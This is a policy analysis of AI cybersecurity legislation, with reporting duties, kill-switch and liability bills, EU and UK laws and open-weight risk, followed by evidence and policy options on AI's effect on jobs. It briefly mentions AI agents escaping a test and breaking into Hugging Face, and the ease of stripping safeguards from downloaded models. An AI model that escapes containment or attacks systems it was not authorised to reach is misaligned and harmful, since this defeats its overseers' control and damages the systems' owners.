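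Other proposals differ on whether reporting should be mandatory. A framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, would require prompt reports of dangerous cyber capabilities and failed safeguards as well as incidents. The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, sponsored by Representative Deborah Ross, would support voluntary reports of flaws in AI systems, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A voluntary system suits outside researchers, who have no duty to look for flaws and might stop if reporting became a burden.

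Reports to a government office don't protect anyone until the office warns the people at risk. The June order's clearinghouse could issue these warnings for software flaws, but if agents escape from a test, the owners of the systems they are heading for need to be warned within hours.

The AI Kill Switch Act is meant for that kind of emergency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed it on 23 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, as Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports. Companies would have to keep the technical means to stop a model, suspend accounts and cut off users.

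The bill generally covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Ted Lieu's office says the penalties would be up to $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. If Congress passed this bill and the FRONTIER Act unchanged, two departments would have emergency powers over the same models, and a company could receive conflicting orders during an attack.

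### Liability and standards for agents

American law deals fairly well with a person who uses AI to break into a computer, and the June order directs prosecutors to prioritise such cases. The law is harder to apply when an AI agent breaks in without anyone intending it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue, but most of its offences require someone to break in knowingly or intentionally, and it bars claims over negligently designed software.

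Two bills are meant to close this gap by letting victims of hacking sue the developers and operators of AI agents. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Chris Murphy (D-Connecticut) sponsor the AI Agent Accountability Act, and Representative Trahan sponsors the CLAIM Act. Crowell & Moring lists both among the cybersecurity bills likely to matter in the next Congress.

What such a law achieves will depend on how courts divide the blame between developers and operators. OpenAI both developed and operated the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so that case is simple. But a delivery company might use an agent based on another firm's model and give it the passwords to its suppliers' systems, which the agent might then use to get into payroll records. The delivery company chose what the agent could reach, while the model's developer trained and tested it. Holding operators liable encourages them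 to give agents fewer permissions, and holding developers liable encourages them to train their models better. But if developers have to pay even when they took every reasonable precaution, they may stop selling to small customers.

Whichever rule Congress chooses, liability does nothing about an anonymous gang, and compensation arrives years after an attack disables a hospital's computers. But a judge can award damages for a $10 million break-in, which no definition of catastrophic risk would cover.

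Courts also need some idea of what reasonable care means, and the Stop Rogue AI Act could provide it. The bill, also from Gottheimer and Lawler, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish standards for organisations that use agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would cover continuous monitoring, records that an agent can't alter, and an up-to-date list of every agent on a network. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, the list matters because staff can start agents on their own and suppliers can build them into other software, so most organisations don't know how many they have.

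NIST can't fine companies that ignore its advice, because it is not a regulator. Its standards usually gain force when government contracts, insurers or courts adopt them, so the standards bill and the liability bills would work better together. NIST would also have to revise the standards often, because this technology changes a lot in a year.

### Help for defenders

CISA helps civilian government departments and the owners of hospitals, power grids and water systems. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for it in the 2027 fiscal year, an increase of $77 million, or 3%. MeriTalk reports that the proposal includes more than $60 million for hiring, at least ten regional offices and an adviser for every state. If each new employee costs $200,000 a year, $60 million pays for 300 people, about six per state. The proposal also makes at least $5 million available for tests of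 civilian agencies' defences, including AI-enabled ones. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, $5 million would pay for nearly 30,000 attempts. That is far more than anyone could follow up, and fixing what the tests find costs more than running them.

Anthropic proposes that the government fund CISA and similar bodies to handle 10 to 100 times today's volume of reported flaws and respond in under seven days. The range is so wide that it is better read as a warning than a plan, and the proposal names no budget. But a surge in reports could quickly overwhelm an office. If it can process 1,000 reports a month and AI tools start sending it 10,000, it will have 54,000 unprocessed reports after six months, and a report arriving then would wait four and a half years for its turn. Even a well-funded office would have to sort reports by severity and reject false alarms automatically.

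The White House order's clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, is a first step. It is meant to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm them and set priorities for repair. The order also asks officials to look for grant money for developers of AI tools that detect flaws. Repair is already the bottleneck, so grants to the volunteers who maintain open-source software would probably do more good. Anthropic recommends funding maintenance, security audits and a move to programming languages that prevent common memory errors, but again doesn't specify an amount or a recipient.

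Companies also need legal protection when they share information about attacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them do so without breaking antitrust law. It lapsed briefly in autumn 2025. The House draft published in June 2026 would extend it through the 2035 fiscal year, though a long-term renewal had run into opposition, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress wrote the law before modern AI models existed. It covers methods of defeating a security control, which might include a trick that gets a model to drop its safeguards. It is less clear whether the law covers how developers vet customers, which Anthropic also wants companies to be free to share.

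Anthropic's boldest proposal for defenders is a binding patch schedule for operators of critical infrastructure, adjusted for each sector. CISA's directives to civilian federal agencies are a precedent. A 2021 directive normally gave agencies two weeks to fix newly listed flaws that attackers were already exploiting. But a water company, unlike a federal agency, may have one part-time technician and pumps that it can't easily switch off. Patching quickly also has risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airlines. A workable schedule would need to allow time for testing and let operators isolate machines they can't patch.

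Such a duty would be unfair without funding. Anthropic proposes that governments pay for engineers to work at small utilities and hospitals, for shared security centres, and for replacing equipment that no longer gets updates. It also suggests a reserve of control equipment for power grids and water systems, because replacements can take a long time to arrive after a destructive attack. These measures would help against attackers whether or not they use AI. They would cost developers almost nothing, and Anthropic could sell its models to many of the organisations that received the money, so governments should get independent estimates of what AI tools would add.

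### The European and British laws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies that sell software and connected devices to design them securely, fix flaws for a support period of normally at least five years, and supply security updates for free. Since September 2026 they have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most other duties apply from December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

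The act addresses several problems that American proposals only mention. It requires automatic updates by default where suitable, which should speed up patching for owners who never think about updates. A company that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell its maintainers and share any fix the company has written. Volunteers who don't sell their software are exempt.

The act doesn't cover the hospital's scanner, because medical devices have separate EU rules. It applies only its reporting duty to most products sold before December 2027, so it does the least to protect the oldest and weakest equipment.

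Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, covers organisations that provide essential services and the companies they depend on. It would extend existing rules to data centres, to firms that run other organisations' computer systems, and to suppliers that regulators designate as critical. They would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and give a fuller account within 72, with fines of up to £17 million or 4% of turnover. A regulator could therefore act against a supplier whose failure would disable many hospitals at once, a case that the EU act's product rules don't fully cover. As introduced, the bill did not apply to central government departments, so the Department for Work and Pensions would have had no duties under it before November's attack.

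Neither text sets a fixed number of days for installing a patch, and neither depends on how much computation went into training a model. A maker has to fix an exploitable flaw whether a frontier model, an older model or a person found it. For most cybercrime, basing the rules on the flaw is better than basing them on a training threshold, though it does nothing to stop a developer's agents from escaping.

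### When open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models are the strongest reason to doubt that developer rules will stay effective. If a downloadable model can do what a restricted one did about six months earlier, an attacker only has to wait. No company can cut off an attacker who runs a downloaded model, and a shutdown order would not stop copies already in circulation. Removing a downloaded model's safeguards is also much easier than bypassing those of a hosted one.

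A lag of a few months still matters when models improve quickly. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, a model four to six months behind the frontier can complete hacking tasks about half as long as those the frontier model can. Developer rules therefore keep ordinary criminals roughly one doubling behind well-prepared defenders. That advantage has to be renewed with every new model, and it helps only if defenders use the time.

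Developers also partly control the lag. Theft of a model's weights would end it immediately, and a competitor can shorten it by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. Anthropic would require developers to protect their weights against insiders as well as outsiders, test those protections regularly, and report attempts at distillation. It would also require evaluators with access to a model without safeguards to secure it, because wider testing creates more places from which a model could be stolen. Anthropic has a commercial reason to want help against distillation, but this doesn't make the security argument wrong.

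Governments have fewer options against models published abroad. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices. That might protect the government from hidden weaknesses in those models, but it would not stop a criminal from using one to attack an American hospital.

Accidents like the Hugging Face attack are different, because developers will usually have the most capable systems before anyone else does. Duties to contain agents, monitor them and report escapes would remain useful even if the lag disappeared. Restrictions on customers' access should have review dates tied to measurements of the lag, because they would stop being useful without it.

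### Which proposals are ready

The instruments differ greatly in how much work they still need. An executive order, for example, already has legal effect, but a later president can revoke it in a day.

| Stage | Instruments | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| In force | EU reporting duties for product makers | The remaining duties, from December 2027 |
| In force, but voluntary for developers | June 2026 order; agreements with CAISI; staged access | Published procedures and a basis in statute |
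| Drafted | American AI Security Act; AI Kill Switch Act; AI Agent Accountability Act; CLAIM Act; Stop Rogue AI Act | Passage by Congress, then regulations or standards in several cases |
| Drafted | Extension of the 2015 information-sharing law; CISA's 2027 budget; the British bill | Final votes |
| Only named | Larger disclosure capacity; patch schedules for infrastructure; open-source funding; shared security centres; equipment reserve | A responsible agency, a budget and legal text |

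Congress has been slow even with the less controversial drafts. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by 17 September none of the bills from the Great American AI Act package that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. Representative Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a December vote. Bills that haven't passed by 3 January 2027 expire with the current Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to take up AI safety and cybersecurity, but a Republican president can veto what they pass.

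Patch schedules are probably the easiest of the named proposals to turn into law, because CISA's directives offer a model and each sector's regulator knows its equipment. The proposal for disclosure capacity is further from becoming law, because nobody has published a good estimate of how many genuine flaws AI tools will report next year, and handling ten times today's volume would require a very different budget from handling a hundred times.

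## What is known about AI's effect on jobs

Tests of a model can't measure unemployment, so economists use payrolls, job advertisements and household surveys, which also reflect interest rates, the pandemic and everything else that affects hiring. Up to the summer of 2026, American data showed no general loss of jobs to AI, but they did show fewer young people working in the occupations that AI could affect most. Economists disagree about the cause of that decline.

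### How automation changes employment

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. An insurance claims clerk, for example, reads forms, checks them against the policy, rings customers and approves payments. If software does the reading and checking, each claim takes less of the clerk's time.

Each claim also becomes cheaper to process. If the company lowers its prices, it may sell more policies and have more claims to process. Whether it then needs more clerks or fewer depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price. Suppose pay is the company's only cost, the software is free and customers get the whole saving. If each claim needs 20% less labour, the price falls by 20% and employment becomes 0.8^(1−ε) times what it was, where ε is the elasticity.

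| Elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | None |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

In practice software costs money and companies keep some of the saving as profit, so prices fall by less and clerks do worse than in the table. But customers who pay less for insurance can spend the difference elsewhere, which creates work in other industries.

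Automation also creates tasks that nobody did before. Computers removed much of the work of typists and filing clerks but created jobs for network engineers and web designers. Even when new tasks eventually outnumber the old ones, they can come too late for the people who lost their jobs.

The speed of job losses matters as much as the total. Suppose AI eventually displaces 16 million American workers, about a tenth of the workforce, and each takes six months to find another job. If this happens over ten years, about 800,000 of them are out of work at any time, which adds roughly half a percentage point to the unemployment rate. If it happens over two years, the number is four million and the increase is more than two points. Finding a job would probably also take longer, because so many people would be looking at once.

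### A small gain or a collapse in wages

Two economic models published in 2024 show how far apart the forecasts can be. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving in those tasks:

- AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by pay, and employers would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years. That makes 4.6% of all tasks.
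- In experiments, AI tools saved about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost of these tasks, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.
- 4.6% of 14.4% is 0.66%, which is the gain in productivity over the whole ten years.

Acemoglu then lowered the figure to 0.53%, because the experiments had used tasks that are fairly easy for AI to learn.

He was estimating productivity, but his inputs also imply a limit on job losses. If employers used the whole 27% saving to cut jobs and no new work appeared, they would need about 1.2% less labour after ten years. That is roughly two million American jobs, as many as in the earlier example of office layoffs, but over ten years instead of 18 months.

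In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh start from the possibility that AI will learn to do every task a person can do. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that AI automates the simpler ones first. In one scenario, AI can do every task within 20 years, and in another, within five. Output grows much faster than it does today. Wages rise at first, because the tasks that still need people become more valuable, and then collapse.

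Under full automation, wages collapse because no employer will pay a person much more than the cost of a machine that does the same work. If a computer can do a bookkeeper's work for $4,000 a year, competition pushes the bookkeeper's pay towards $4,000. The bookkeeper has no other job to move to, because machines can do them all. Companies can keep adding machines, so output keeps growing, and the income goes to whoever owns the machines. Wages can fall before automation is complete if displaced workers move into the remaining tasks faster than companies invest in the equipment those workers need.

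The two models' results differ because of their assumptions about how many tasks will still need people. Changing Acemoglu's other numbers doesn't remove the difference. Even if employers found AI profitable for half of the affected tasks and the labour saving were 54%, the gain would be only about 2.9% in ten years. His formula is also an approximation for small changes, so it can't describe an economy in which machines do nearly everything. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. The dispute is therefore mostly about what AI will be able to do, which economists are no better able to predict than anyone else.

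### More code but little more software

Evidence since 2024 suggests that AI saves more on some individual tasks than Acemoglu estimated, but that the savings are smaller for a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

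AI tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers who used all three worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people later in the process, who still have to review the code and decide what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is the amount of code and H is the amount of human review, both starting at 1. Even unlimited code raises output by only 26% unless people also review more.

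If work is measured by commits, 36% of the programmers might seem able to do as much as before, compared with 77% if it is measured by releases. The figure based on releases is a better guide to how many people a company needs, though neither accounts for demand for more software.

Demand for new software has been weak so far. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use during the applications' first three months. Their data exclude software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry. The data also show newer tools taking over later stages of software development. If agents learn to review code reliably, the need for human review will protect programmers' jobs less than it does now.

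### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from a Stanford University study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The study divides occupations into five groups by exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up. The August 2026 update covers November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026.

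In that time, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

The total number of young people in work hardly changed, so the 19% gap doesn't mean that AI has destroyed 19% of their jobs. For every 100 young workers employed in 2022, 57 had more exposed jobs and 43 had less exposed ones. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6% across the whole sample, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

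The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, while young workers left exposed jobs at a lower rate than before. The gap also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic data that separate conversations in which people hand a task to Claude from those in which they use it to help with their own work. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people often handed tasks over, but it did not fall in the same way where people mostly used Claude as an assistant. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, although Claude itself sorted the conversations.

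Several other results weaken the case:

- Exposed occupations employ more graduates. When the researchers allow for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. But AI may do best at exactly what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect.
- Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, and some of the later decline only reversed that. Of a fall of about 30 points since mid-2020, 13 returned the gap to its earlier level and 17 took it below.
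- A large government survey shows a much smaller difference. Between 2022 and 2024 the most exposed occupations fell behind by about 2% in that survey, which could be chance, compared with 13% in the ADP sample.

The last point is the most serious, because ADP's sample contains too many large companies and exposed occupations to represent the country. However, the survey comparison stops in 2024, and the gap has widened since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured what AI caused.

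### Remote work as a rival explanation

Jobs that AI can help with are mostly jobs that people can do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.77 between exposure to AI and suitability for remote work, with software developers near the top of both lists and electricians near the bottom. A study that measures only exposure to AI could therefore mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

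Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring. New employees learn by asking questions and watching colleagues, and managers find it harder to train and supervise people who work from home. If juniors learn more slowly and take up more of senior colleagues' time, a company has less reason to hire them.

Lambert and Schindler tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work are each associated with a similar fall in the junior share of new hires when analysed separately. When the two are analysed together, the fall associated with AI shrinks much more than the fall associated with remote work. In one version of the test, the AI figure drops from 1.3 to 0.4 percentage points and the remote work figure from 1.7 to 1.4. Companies that had actually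 offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also later hired a smaller share of juniors.

David Deming, a Harvard economist, told NPR that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Joshua Mask of Temple University found lower pay among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm to new workers in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

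Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford have a good reply, because even among jobs that mostly can't be done from home, young people's employment grew more slowly where exposure to AI was higher. The exposed jobs in this group include bank teller, receptionist and office clerk. The Stanford team also applied a method close to Lambert and Schindler's to its payroll records and still found an effect associated with AI. The disagreement may therefore come from the data, since the Stanford team used payrolls and Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job advertisements.

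Remote work also doesn't easily explain why the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after most offices had settled into a routine. Remote work and AI probably both contribute, and they may be connected. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the economics newsletter Forked Lightning, suggests that remote work broke office jobs into digital pieces that AI could later take over. How much each cause contributes matters for policy, because employers could address problems with remote supervision by bringing trainees into the office more often.

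### Unemployment among recent graduates

If AI were keeping many recent graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment rate should rise. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment Among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for such a rise in the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. They chose the summer because many graduates start looking for work then, and 2026 because it may be the first year in which enough employers used AI for an effect to appear.

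Fairlie and Wu found no jump in unemployment among recent US graduates. Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) reports that 7.3% of graduates aged 22 to 25 who had not gone on to further study were unemployed in summer 2026, compared with 6.3% to 7.8% in earlier summers since 2022. Their rate had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the increase in 2026 was still not significant. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations suited to remote work.

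These results are more compatible with the Stanford study than they seem. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures, but adds to the gap in the Stanford figures. Such surveys are also imprecise for small groups. If one reached 1,000 recent graduates and found 7.3% unemployed, the margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points either way, enough to hide a moderate effect.

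Young workers outside the jobs that AI threatens are also struggling. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen over three years among young people without degrees, although they are much less likely to have jobs exposed to AI. It concludes that AI is probably not the main cause. A weak market for first-time job seekers would produce the same pattern.

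### What people expect next

Forecasts span almost the whole range between Acemoglu's model and Korinek and Suh's. Two from 2025 differ largely in how quickly they expect AI to displace workers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In August, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that wide adoption would displace 6% to 7% of American workers but raise unemployment by only about half a percentage point during the transition, because most would find other work.

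Fairlie and Wu's results so far don't support a worry they quote from Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, that the graduates of 2026 might face their highest unemployment in years. But Fairlie and Wu expect that the graduates of 2027 and later could be hit harder if employers keep using AI more intensively.

Other researchers are reluctant to forecast. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no prediction. The economist Jed Kolko, quoted by Good Morning America, called the existing research "collectively inconclusive" and said it has limited predictive value because the list of jobs at risk will change as the technology improves. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) plans for three scenarios, with unemployment of about 5%, unemployment of about 10%, and an even more severe disruption, but does not give the likelihood of each.

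People who sell or finance AI make some of the most dramatic predictions about jobs. They have the same commercial interest in these predictions as in warnings about hacking, though Amodei could still be right.

### Why the data can't settle the question

Most of these studies measure exposure to AI rather than use of it. The ratings used by both the Stanford team and Lambert and Schindler estimate which tasks a language model could speed up. A law firm that uses AI every day can therefore have the same exposure as one that has banned it.

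Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on when the survey was done and who was asked. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* reports that 3.7% of firms in the Census Bureau's business survey said they used AI in September 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite later surveys of American workers in which close to half said they used it. The spread of AI between the surveys probably explains much of the difference, but a survey of firms also counts small and large firms equally, and workers often use chatbots that their employer didn't pay for.

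Data on who uses AI would not be enough to show its effect on jobs, because firms that adopt it differ from those that don't. Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago told NPR that the companies spending most on AI subscriptions are hiring the most, Infobae reports. AI may be helping them grow, or growing companies may have more money for software. Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard were able to study the question better in Denmark by linking surveys of AI use to official employment records. They found little effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, but that was before AI agents could do long tasks alone.

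Official statistics also arrive late or lack detail. The government survey that the Stanford team used as its national benchmark had data only up to 2024, although the team was writing in August 2026. The monthly household survey is up to date but includes too few young people in each occupation to show much.

Large American companies generally have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but federal law doesn't require them to say whether AI was a cause. Voluntary explanations are hard to interpret, because a company might blame AI to impress investors or avoid mentioning it so as not to upset staff. *The impact of AI on the early career labor market*, from the American graduate recruitment association NACE, draws on a 2026 survey in which just over a quarter of employers said that AI had reduced the need for tasks done by entry-level workers. It did not find that this had eliminated the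 entry-level jobs themselves.

Some proposals for displaced workers include better reporting of layoffs. That would still miss the main change in the Stanford data, because a company that stops recruiting graduates has no layoffs to report.

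## Policies for displaced workers and for sharing the gains

Governments already have most of the tools they would need if AI put many people out of work, including unemployment insurance, retraining schemes and income taxes. But in the United States, many of these tools reach too few people or start too late. It is also unclear who would pay for them if wages shrank, because most federal revenue comes from taxes on wages.

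Proposals multiplied in 2026, an election year. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report from the Washington research institute Brookings, calls them "a soup, not a plan". They include measuring the disruption to jobs, replacing lost income, slowing automation and giving the public a share of the profits.

### Counting AI-related job losses

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to disclose AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor for a public report, according to his office's *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (2026).

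The weak point of this reporting is that employers have to identify the cause of layoffs themselves. A bank that closes 50 branches, moves their customers to an app with a chatbot and dismisses 600 tellers could honestly blame AI, online banking or a long decline in branch visits. Brookings notes that critics already accuse some companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs caused by overhiring. If a tax or legal duty depended on the reported number, companies would have an incentive not to blame AI and might report no AI layoffs. A useful form would also ask about vacancies that a company decided not to fill.

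Better statistics would avoid the question of motive. Employers already file wage records with state unemployment offices, but in most states these show only who paid whom and how much. A second Warner bill in the U.S. Senate, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), would pay states to add job titles, hours and locations. Economists could then see whether firms were hiring fewer junior programmers without having to rely on data from one payroll company's customers. The bill sets aside $3 million for a study of such gaps in the data, with first results after 90 days.

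Wage records would not show who uses AI, so Anthropic recommends requiring AI developers, including itself, and other firms to report how they deploy AI and how it affects workers. It also wants a small government unit to track AI's spread through each sector of the economy and warn when a policy response is due. Anthropic publishes its own index of how people use Claude, but acknowledges that one company's data is incomplete.

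Sen. Mark Warner and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, have also proposed a commission. Under their Economy of the Future Commission Act, members of Congress and outside experts would publish expected employment changes within seven months of enactment and recommend legislation within 13, on subjects including retraining, unemployment insurance and tax. Warner's office lists endorsers including Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, but no trade union.

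A commission could give both parties a valuable shared set of facts, but it could also become a reason to wait. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the recommendations would arrive in April 2028, and only then would Congress start to write a law. Equitable Growth, a research group focused on inequality, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* that uncertainty about the pace of job loss does not justify delay. That seems right for repairs to existing programmes, because the repairs would help in any recession.

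### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's pay for a limited time after a layoff. Anthropic calls it the most direct, tested and rapidly scalable way to support displaced workers. But it needs improvement before it could cope with a large shock, because many states still run it on old computer systems. During the pandemic, these systems took months to deliver emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

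Benefits are also low for the office workers most exposed to AI. Florida, for example, has long capped them at $275 a week, so someone who earned $100,000 a year would get about 14% of their former pay.

Many people don't qualify for unemployment insurance. Applicants generally need a recent record of earnings, so a graduate who never found a first job is ineligible, even though the signs of harm are clearest among young people in occupations exposed to AI. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* warns that the system will exclude millions of workers whom AI may affect unless policymakers change it.

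Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. Extended Benefits, a programme created in 1970, adds more weeks when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic says the programme's triggers can work late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. The triggers generally require unemployment to be both high and higher than in previous years. That suits a recession, but if AI raised unemployment permanently, the previous years' rates would eventually be just as high, and the extra weeks would stop while people were still out of work.

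Anthropic would make extensions automatic and uniform across states. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει επιβολή φόρου στα ρομπότ και τετραήμερη εργασία* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a similar OpenAI proposal for temporary support that would start automatically when indicators of AI disruption reached set levels. The main advantage is that workers would not have to wait for Congress to act.

The evidence for longer unemployment benefits is fairly good. Studies that Anthropic cites found that extensions during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. But those slumps were temporary. If a worker's occupation is disappearing, another six months of benefits may only delay a move to a different one.

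Some writers would improve this system and add nothing else. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues that if Congress had created wage or training subsidies for radiologists, and AI had then not displaced them, the money would have gone to one group for no reason. It favors general support for anyone who needs it, whether after an AI shock or a financial crisis.

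America's experience with foreign trade supports this view. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered training and income support to people who lost their jobs to imports, but it failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, according to Equitable Growth (2026). Officials had to establish that trade had caused the job losses before anyone could get help. This would be harder to do for AI, because its use isn't recorded the way imports are at customs.

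The Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, is working on a compromise called "livelihood insurance". Broad changes in an occupation would trigger payments, so individuals would not have to prove anything. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists the project among 14 that share $1 million in grants, with results due in 2027. Someone would still have to decide which occupations qualify, so the radiologist problem would remain.

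### Wage insurance

Displaced workers often find new jobs that pay less. Unemployment insurance stops when they start the new job, and wage insurance would then cover part of the difference in pay for a limited time.

The United States has run a wage insurance programme for workers displaced by trade, called Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance. It paid half of the difference between old and new pay, up to a total of $10,000 over two years. Workers had to be at least 50 and earn no more than $50,000 a year in the new job. A 55-year-old who went from earning $60,000 a year to a full-time job at $42,000 would have received the full $10,000 over two years, because half of the $18,000 gap is $9,000 a year.

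| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of pay | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Half of the loss | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Payment, up to the $10,000 limit | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| Total income | $51,000 | $43,000 |

The payments run out after about 13 months and cover 28% of the two-year loss. A 45-year-old would get nothing. An office manager whose pay fell from $110,000 to $60,000 would also get nothing, because the new job pays more than the $50,000 limit. Congress set that limit in 2002, when it was worth about $90,000 in today's money. The programme hasn't accepted new groups of workers since July 2022, when Congress let its authority lapse.

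*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by Benjamin Hyman and colleagues, provides the best American evidence. It compares workers just above and just below the programme's age limit, and finds that those who qualified spent less time out of work. On Anthropic's reading of the study, the programme paid for itself because the government saved on unemployment benefits and collected more income tax. The payment probably made a lower-paid job worth taking sooner, which helped workers avoid the long gaps between jobs that tend to reduce later pay.

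Results elsewhere are weaker. A Canadian trial in the 1990s was more generous than the American scheme, covering 75% of lost pay for up to two years, but it had little effect on how quickly people found work. Few people used a German scheme for older workers, and its evaluators found no clear effect on employment.

The American result may also not carry over to a large AI shock. Hyman and colleagues studied fairly small groups of older workers in a much larger job market. If two million office workers were competing for the same lower-paid jobs, a subsidy that helped one get hired sooner might leave another waiting longer. Employers might also offer lower wages if they knew the government would make up half the difference.

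Covering two million people like the worker in the example would cost $20 billion over two years, which is affordable. The evidence is good enough to justify reviving the programme and testing it on younger and better-paid workers, but not assuming that a national scheme would also pay for itself.

### Retraining

Politicians of both parties like retraining, but its record is mixed. Brookings says the United States spends little on it by international standards and gets a poor return. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and others criticise the usual approach as "train and pray", because workers train without knowing whether a job will follow.

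Shorter courses linked to particular employers and industries do better. Anthropic cites trials in which they significantly raised participants' incomes. However, the successful programmes usually screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, so the average displaced worker might gain less. Job counselling and help with job searches raise earnings modestly, and computer systems that recommend vacancies have had modest effects on how many people find work.

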